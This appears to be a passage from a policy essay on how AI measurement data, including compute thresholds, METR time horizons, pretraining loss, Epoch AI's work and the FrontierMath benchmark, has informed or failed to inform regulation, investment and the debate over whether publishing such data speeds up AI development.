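The legal texts don't support crediting Epoch AI's data for these two numbers, as secondary accounts sometimes do. The order gives 10^26 without a source or calculation, as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better. The AI Act cites no dataset for 10^25, and a recital describes training compute as one of several rough guides to a model's capabilities. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure arbitrary.

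The indirect evidence is a little more helpful. In December 2023 the Commission said publicly that its threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the Commission must have used an outside estimate, private information or a good guess. Epoch had published an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but other estimates were also circulating.

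Epoch's visible role began after the EU had chosen its threshold. A later European Commission Q&A cites Epoch for the estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. According to the European Commission (2025), the expert project that produced this study also informed the Commission's guidelines for model developers. Officials therefore used Epoch's work to explain and apply the threshold, but these documents don't show that they chose the threshold because of it.

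The two thresholds also had different purposes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed the frontier of the time between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold covered the best existing models, while the American one covered only models that nobody was yet known to have built. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports, the frontier takes about 17 months to rise by a factor of ten, which is the gap between the two thresholds.

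President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 was the first model above the order's threshold of 10^26. The order covered plans to train models as well as finished models, so developers may have privately notified the government before the revocation. But the Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule for regular reporting.

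The European threshold had the opposite problem. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. A legal summary on Lexis+, citing Epoch, lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 among them. By late 2026, Epoch's highest estimate for any model was 94 times the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would cross the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

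The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Erben and colleagues had proposed regular reviews. In April it had not committed to a change. Its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* still gives the threshold as 10^25 and describes it as "currently under review". Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

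The count alone can't show that the threshold should rise, so this is not a clear case of good data failing to change a decision. If the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, as the Commission has described it, 10^25 is out of date. If it is meant to catch models that could do serious harm, a model just above 10^25 is no safer today than in 2023. Such a model is probably more capable now, because developers get more out of each operation, although society may also have had time to adapt. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, so part of the burden of a low threshold is having to make that argument. Publishing the count made the choice more urgent but did not settle which purpose the EU should prefer.

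Reports about the thresholds introduced new errors. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* described 10^26 as a number of calculations each second, but the order meant the total over the whole of training. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations a second, and a cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. More recently, the business site Tech Jack Solutions reported that the number of models above the European threshold had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Epoch had counted more than 30 almost a year earlier, so the jump almost certainly came from the site's sources and not from a real increase in models. Anyone can check this against Epoch's public database, but a busy official who saw only the headline might have concluded that AI development had suddenly sped up.

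### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon has no comparable legal role. It has mostly affected forecasts and the public debate about how fast AI is improving, and readers have often misinterpreted it.

If t is the time a task takes a skilled person and h is the model's time horizon, the curve that METR fits has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50% whatever the value of β. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The curve then gives these chances of success:

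| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model with a four-hour horizon completes about 94% of the quarter-hour tasks and 20% of the two-day ones. It may take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the software can run unattended.

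METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025 with caveats, but the chart spread much further than the caveats. In early 2026 *MIT Technology Review* called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, opens with the question of what it means to give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's *Notes* page lists a reply to common misinterpretations by Thomas Kwa, dated 22 January 2026, ten months after the chart appeared. Two months later Alexander Barry examined how much the estimates depend on METR's modelling choices.

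In another entry in its *Notes*, METR examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of them. METR's time horizons also depend largely on automatic scoring, so a task counted as a success may still leave a person with work to do.

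The estimates are less exact than they look in hours and minutes. When METR announced the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, its 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. To see why, suppose for simplicity that 200 tasks range from one second to 16 hours, with the same number in each doubling of length. That range contains about 16 doublings, so each has about 13 tasks. A model doubles its horizon by solving 13 more tasks, and an error in scoring six would move the estimate by nearly 40%. Estimates near the top of the range are even less certain, because there are few longer tasks that the model might fail.

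Readers who skip the error bars can still misjudge the growth rate. METR originally reported a headline figure of one doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Its later estimate for models since 2023 implies 6.9-fold annual growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates about tenfold annual growth for models released since 2024. All three can be fair summaries of the same series because they start in different years.

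METR can now make little use of time horizons for the strongest models, which have passed the 16 hours that its tasks can reliably measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". They now use METR's own capability index, the MCI, as well as time horizons. METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on a month-long task takes months, and by then a new model may have passed that length too.

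### The same models on two scales

A chart of time horizons in hours, on a linear scale, curves sharply upwards. Epoch's capability index gives a nearly straight line for many of the same models, with one bend in 2024. Readers who see only one of these charts may expect explosive or steady improvement, depending on which one they see.

The two disagree far less than they appear to. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report (2026) explains that the index needs at least four benchmark scores for each model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch fits the scores with the formula

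expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The formula for time horizons has the same shape if C stands for the logarithm of h and D for the logarithm of t. Index points therefore correspond to doublings of the time horizon, and not to hours.

Since 2024, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen about 14 points a year, while time horizons have grown about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. Four points on the index therefore correspond to roughly one doubling. At these rates, over two years the index would rise by 28 points and a 1-hour time horizon would grow to 100 hours. The same test results can look like gradual or explosive progress, depending on the measure.

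Both scales can usually rank two models correctly, but neither measures how much better the models have become in ways that matter to a minister. On a scale of hours, each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress, so one routine update can look larger than everything before it. On the index, the size of a point depends on Epoch's assumption that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve. Disagreements about whether progress is "exponential" are therefore partly about which scale to use, and data alone can't resolve that.

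Whether progress has accelerated is a better subject for debate, because it can be checked against different measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change of pace in four metrics. It found that progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. If so, the acceleration was real but did not extend to AI capabilities in general.

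In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist breaks the frontier trend down by company and points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's rate of improvement also rose by a factor of about two, but only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps by adopting the same training method at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. The argument rests on a few noisy data points, but nostalgebraist could not have made it if Epoch had published only the frontier trend and not the scores of individual models.

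### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time, almost all of it for the main training run, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips.

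Outsiders could check whether the number of chip-hours was plausible. By a standard rule, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of text). V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The main run used 2.66 million chip-hours, which means each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run training often achieves a similar rate, so the hours were believable. The dispute was about what people compared them with.

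On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in the American App Store. Press reports contrasted the $5.6 million with what American companies were spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres. The consultancy SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

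| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Chip time for training one model, at an assumed rent |
| GPT-4 | More than $100 million | Training, with no public breakdown |
| DeepSeek's servers, as SemiAnalysis estimated | About $1.6 billion | Hardware for all of the company's work |
| Stargate | Up to $500 billion over four years | Planned data centres for training and use |

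GPT-4 appears to have cost 18 times as much to train as V3, but it was almost two years older and costs had been falling quickly. Stargate's planned cost was almost 90,000 times V3's, but it covered a whole company's infrastructure rather than one training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which made V3 cheaper but roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had a reason to play the achievement down, although other analysts made the same point.

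On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Many investors had apparently concluded that if developers could train good models so cheaply, they would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

The $5.6 million cost figure had been public for a month before the share price fell, along with a list of what it left out. Its effect came when everybody was looking at it and knew that everybody else was too. This fits Morris and Shin's model, in which people want to match one another's actions. An investor who had read the technical report and understood the figure might still have sold, expecting others to sell. But R1's performance and the app's popularity were also real news that week, and nobody can separate their effect on the share price from that of the cost figure.

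It is also hard to show that investors were wrong. Cheaper training can reduce demand for chips, or increase it because more developers can afford to train models and more customers can afford to use them. Less than six months later, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, so investors who sold on 27 January probably regretted it. But the later price also reflects much that nobody knew in January.

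Governments drew conflicting lessons too. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Some commentators took the low cost as proof that American limits on selling chips to China had failed, while Amodei argued that the limits now mattered more. V3's training compute was only a third of the European legal threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so the model that caused the most alarm that winter would have triggered neither.

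DeepSeek did not mislead anyone who read the relevant paragraph, but its careful caveat helped almost nobody once people quoted the figure without it. A publisher can reduce this risk by putting a number's limits in its name. "Chip rental for the final training run" is clumsier than "training cost", but a journalist would have found it harder to compare with the budget for Stargate.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

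On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a data series that outsiders could not have produced. Before a company teaches a model to answer questions or write code on request, it trains a base model to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model does this. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

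In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure and use it to inform safety standards. He accepted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for common safety measures outweighed that. He proposed that each company commit to limits based partly on loss, and not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed level.

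Two days later METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It used OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the more than three years before the break and would fall by 0.12 in the nine months after it.

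While at Epoch, Denain had pointed out that only company staff could see gains in pretraining. OpenAI's record let outsiders see some of these gains. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed laboratory against the common belief that pretraining had stopped improving.

Others could dispute METR's reading because they had the same data points. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Such a burst would make the line steep for a while without any lasting change of pace. The user thought METR should have included this explanation, and called its main chart clickbait.

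Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also collected doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and it was unclear whether the figures allowed for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out code was small. The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted that it was.

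Someone tracking only pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that AI progress had nearly stalled. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet nobody thinks the two are equally capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure. If those are points on Epoch's index, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

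In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI published its own, and wrote that he was "responding in kind". This is good evidence that one disclosure can prompt another. But Kaplan argued that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. According to Lorica, one concern is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data.

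On 5 December METR offered a possible reason why loss had broken from its trend while the capability indexes had not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Within two weeks, a trend estimate, a rival explanation, a second company's data and an attempt to reconcile the measures had all been published.

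Anyone could refit OpenAI's trend lines, move the breakpoint or drop a model, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the base models on different text, confirm that the code had stayed out of the training data, or learn whether OpenAI had kept back other series that showed something else. Even so, publishing the data was much better than just announcing that progress had accelerated. By contrast, under an earlier arrangement with Anthropic, METR saw detailed internal evidence but could publish only a little of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with other trend lines, and a sudden jump followed by a more moderate acceleration seemed to fit quite well. Readers could not test this properly, because Anthropic had not allowed METR to share most of the data.

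### Epoch's evidence of its own influence

Epoch AI's 2025 impact report is the fullest public account of who uses AI trend data. It counts 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports, twice as many as in 2024, and 987,000 website users. A Federal Reserve note and an International Energy Agency report cite Epoch's work. Epoch's staff briefed members of Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate. They also carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations for clients including the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and investment firms.

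This is strong evidence that the data reach influential people, which is one of the steps in Sevilla's argument. The testimonials go slightly further by describing how people used Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving told Epoch that its reports had often supplied values for an analysis of AI timelines, on which the organisation's grants partly depend. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on German strategy, which then informed conversations with senior policymakers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that a method Epoch helped develop supports "a wide variety of decision-making" about the company's internal models.

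None of these people names a decision that the data changed. Fox's account comes closest, but it describes only a conversation. To show an improvement, Epoch would need to identify a choice, establish what the decider would have done without the data, and give some reason to think the new choice was better. This is difficult because few officials can honestly say what they would have thought otherwise, and many have agreed to keep their discussions private. Epoch also chose which replies to print, in a document that asks for $3 million in donations, so it was unlikely to include a case where an official misread the data.

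Epoch could collect better evidence at modest cost. Before a briefing, it could ask officials to estimate a figure and say which option they prefer, then ask again afterwards and a year later. It could also publish the cases in which its data had no effect or misled someone. The effort might be worthwhile because data that opposing sides accept could narrow an argument, even if no one can trace the effect to a particular vote. In one testimonial, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote that "all camps" in Washington trust Epoch.

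### Waiting for more evidence

A government can also cite a lack of data as a reason not to act. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He wrote that he would not settle for a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. By then, Epoch had been publishing trends in training compute for more than two years. Newsom had other objections, including that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, so better data would probably not have changed his decision.

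In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues defended the demand for evidence. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They said governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. On this view, asking for more data means asking for action, because much of the data will not exist unless a law or an incentive leads someone to produce it.

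Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned of the danger earlier that year in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable but argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. Researchers can document existing harms more easily than unprecedented ones, and companies control much of what anyone can study. The paper also noted that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. It proposed 15 goals for laws to help governments find and study AI risks, and judged that seven jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, could do much more.

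The two papers make largely similar practical proposals, and both favour rules that make companies disclose information and let outsiders examine their systems. They disagree mainly about what a government should do before the results arrive. Bommasani and his colleagues worry more that rules based on speculation could burden useful work and miss the actual dangers, while Casper and his co-authors worry more about harm that occurs while officials wait.

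In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to prepare for fast progress, preparing at once costs 4 units and waiting for the signal costs 3 on average, provided that nothing happens in the meantime. Suppose that fast progress, if it is coming, has a chance x of arriving before the signal, and that the unprepared government then loses 10. The expected cost of waiting becomes 3 + 2.4x, which is less than 4 only if x is below about 42%. A less accurate signal, a larger possible loss or a law that takes years to write would each lower that limit.

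In this calculation, published trend data can favour waiting, by improving the signal, and can also favour acting, by showing that progress is fast, which raises x. A call for more evidence is therefore easier to take seriously if whoever makes it says which figure would be enough and by what date. Pachocki's proposal partly meets this standard, because it ties a measured value to a pause in development that companies would promise in advance. The European threshold has a fixed value but no fixed date for changing it, which is one reason the Commission could keep it under review while dozens of models crossed it.

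Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the veto. He had asked a group of experts to study the question, and several of them later signed the *Science* article. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A supporter of evidence-based policy can argue that the law is better and justified the delay, while a critic can argue that it is both weaker and late. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend every year, from 2027, whether new evidence calls for different definitions, including the compute threshold, though the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

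## Does measuring AI speed up its development?

Publishing measurements of AI could make it develop faster than it otherwise would. In formal race models, news of one developer's progress can lead another to move faster, but these models don't measure how often that happens. The practical debate has mostly been about Epoch AI.

### The charge and Epoch's reply

Jonathan Claybrough, who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, argued publicly that Epoch was making a catastrophe more likely. He said Epoch tells investors and policymakers that AI is very valuable, shows developers which bottlenecks to work around, and builds benchmarks for them to aim at. If nobody yet knows how to control very powerful AI, speeding up development in these ways leaves less time to learn how.

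Claybrough also objected that Epoch's podcast had discussed AI replacing workers within five to ten years without hinting at any danger. Another commenter feared that listeners would conclude that the well-informed people on it weren't worried. Others answered that the podcast's listeners already knew the arguments about risk. That is plausible for a niche podcast's audience, but not for newspaper readers who see a reprinted chart.

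Replying in a personal capacity, Sevilla said that reliable evidence would improve decisions elsewhere, and that Epoch accepts some acceleration in exchange. He named two pieces of work that "plausibly speed up AI development": FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and a paper on distributed training, which splits the training of a model across many machines.

Sevilla's views make this speed-up easier for him to accept. He had become more sceptical about a violent AI takeover and favoured slightly faster development, though he called his beliefs brittle. He and Claybrough could therefore agree on how many days Epoch's work saves developers and still disagree about whether Epoch should do the work.

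The question had come up when Epoch launched in 2022. Someone pointed out that *The Economist* had featured Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale", which might excite people about building larger models. Sevilla thought talk of scaling was unlikely to lead major companies to invest much more, because they already had huge incentives. He also thought people working on AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these topics openly.

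In the same discussion, Epoch recalled at least three cases in which it had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but three in-depth conversations about particular publications had led to no substantive change. Epoch did not name the topics, so outsiders can't judge whether the caution was wise. These cases suggest that Epoch distinguished general trends, which companies already know about, from specific ideas that they might have overlooked.

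Some of the investors and developers whom Claybrough worried about are Epoch's clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for an arm of the investment firm Bridgewater, research on trends in reinforcement learning for Sequoia Capital Global Equities, and work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI shares, which it says will give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch gains when AI companies prosper. Most of its income still comes from donors. Coefficient Giving alone has given about $48 million since June 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026.

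### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano made the most developed defence of publishing despite the risk of acceleration in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that telling people what existing models can and cannot do significantly lowers the risk from powerful AI, even if it brings more investment. Christiano ran the parent organisation of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that became METR, and wrote the piece at the team's request.

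Part of the argument is that understanding AI is valuable in itself. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security. Even cautious developers can fail if they wrongly believe, for example, that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

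He had several reasons to think that publishing measurements speeds up AI development only slightly. The people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. Progress also depends on chips, money, talent and customers, so no single influence can explain much of it. And people who work with models every day already know roughly what they can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

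That last reason is the most convincing, but "everyone else" includes investors. Christiano answers that policy responds more to clear, shared evidence than investment does. He offered no data for this, and the experiments on AI information give it little support, since Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't change people's policy preferences. His ratio of five or ten to one assumes that understanding leads to action, which is among the least secure assumptions in the case for open data.

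Christiano also thought that faster progress on language-model agents might be neutral or even good. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools. He argued that an agent that reaches a given level of ability through steps people can read should be safer than a larger model that does everything internally. Neglecting agents would also leave easy improvements unmade, and developers could then make them all at once when models were more dangerous.

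Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents in 2023 would give back half a day later, because developers would have used up some of the easy gains. If c is the fraction of a day given back and v is the value of a later day relative to a present one, the net effect in present days is

cv − 1.

If c is 0.5, acceleration is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than two present days. Christiano put this ratio, v, at about 2 for technical safety research and higher for policy, which is close to break-even or a little above it. He was open to values of c from 0 to 0.9. The break-even value of v is about 1.1 when c is 0.9 and 4 when c is 0.25.

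This reasoning applies less well to trend data than to agents. Christiano noted that c must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer. He expected c to be above zero in areas with little investment, because they can expand more easily later, and below zero in areas with a lot. For improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power, he put c well below zero. If c were −0.5 and v were 2, each day of acceleration would be as bad as losing two present days. Charts of training compute and data centres might encourage investment in computing power. But they might also lead AI companies to buy existing chips sooner, which Christiano thought would slow later growth, because companies would have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

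Oliver Habryka, who also works on AI risk, objected to the claim about agents. He expected developers to get the best agents by training them end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding the final result rather than steps a person would approve. Agents trained this way would be hard to audit, and he thought this was one of the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference, and offered to bet that written-out reasoning and tool use would matter more and more.

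Both predictions were partly right. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that major gains were coming from spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, much as Habryka expected. But reasoning models also do far better when they write out their reasoning, as Christiano expected. The safety benefit of faster agents now looks doubtful. Habryka nevertheless thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano agreed that the value of understanding was enough to justify it, even without the claim about agents.

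Publishers can also limit what rivals learn. One commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. The team answered that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. METR now publishes a time horizon for each named model. Naming models is more useful to a regulator interested in a particular company, but it also gives companies a ranking to compete over.

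### What people who work on AI risk thought

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned in 2023 to fund research on what language models can do in the real world. She expected the research to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought it would do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI was close, if it was, and by tying precautions to capabilities. She was also wary of the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it harmful.

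To check, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism. The respondents judged whether the funding's effect would be positive or negative, ignoring other uses of the money and time.

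| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No reply | 17 |

Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, so the answer to Cotra's question is that most of these people would not have stopped the project. Their support carries some weight, because people who have made a career of reducing AI risk should be among the first to object to acceleration.

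The survey is much weaker evidence that measurement is beneficial. Cotra chose the sample, told people in the invitation that she thought the benefits were larger, and worked for a major funder of their field. Most respondents said they had independent views, but colleagues who have heard the same arguments for years can all make the same mistake. One respondent, Christiano, is married to Cotra, who disclosed this and made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

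People were also less certain in their comments than the totals suggest. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn. Daniel Kokotajlo was firmly positive, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", feared that tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous ability. His doubts are about the benefits of testing, so they would remain even if testing did little harm by speeding up AI development.

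### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a measurement project can help a developer without the public knowing. Epoch announced this benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept the problems private so that companies could not train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and OpenAI used the result in its marketing. Also on 20 December, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

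*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post from January 2025, said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems, to prevent leaks. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

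Epoch gave different explanations for the late disclosure. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, first said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch later said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but had always been free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying. In June 2025, Epoch said it had told only the contributors who asked. The contract can explain why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but not why many were not told that a company was involved.

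Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics replied that the company could benefit without training on them. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, while running it once on a finished model only shows how good that model is. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but his denial did not cover later models. It is believable for o3, because OpenAI had the problems for at most a few months before announcing that model.

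Comparing scores on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld from OpenAI with scores on the rest can help detect cheating. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose answers it held, outsiders would suspect that it had trained on them. But the comparison can't show whether frequent testing made the models better at mathematics in general, because that would raise scores on both sets.

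It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without Epoch. One commenter estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have paid someone else. But some mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI directly, or asked for more money, so Epoch's name may have helped OpenAI get a good private test somewhat sooner. The gain to AI development was probably small, but contributors who would have refused to work for OpenAI still had reason to feel misled.

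The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Until then, any developer who used the benchmark to guide its research was working partly toward wrong answers, and the same errors affected the scores the public saw.

Epoch has since promised to own its future benchmarks, give companies equitable access, and name the funders to contributors and the public from the start. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a successor, launched in July 2026, made up of problems that no mathematician has solved. Epoch owns it and sells anyone access to the programs that check proposed solutions. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Open sales prevent any one company from securing exclusive access by contract, but they do not answer Claybrough's objection. If ready access to a good test speeds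 up development, selling that access to every developer spreads the benefit more fairly but may also speed up AI more.

### The founding of Mechanize

Besiroglu launched Mechanize in April 2025 with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who had also worked at Epoch. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they said they would produce the data and tests needed to automate work, and hoped to see the economy fully automated "as soon as possible". They pointed out that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath.

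Critics thought this confirmed Claybrough's charge. Donors who worried about AI risk had supported an organisation whose staff then used their expertise to speed up AI, and Epoch had publicly wished them luck. Some asked whether the company would use benchmarks that donors had paid for. Epoch says it might, for a fair price, let departing staff commercialise work they did there.

Defenders answered that Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to make it safe, and that its founders had been open about doubting the usual arguments for AI risk. One of them disclosed an investment in Mechanize. Another doubted that the company would matter, since ambitious start-ups usually fail.

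Mechanize says in a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, that it sells training environments to the leading AI laboratories. A training environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, on which a model can practise. The same task and scoring program can test or train a model, so people who learn to build benchmarks gain a skill that developers will pay for.

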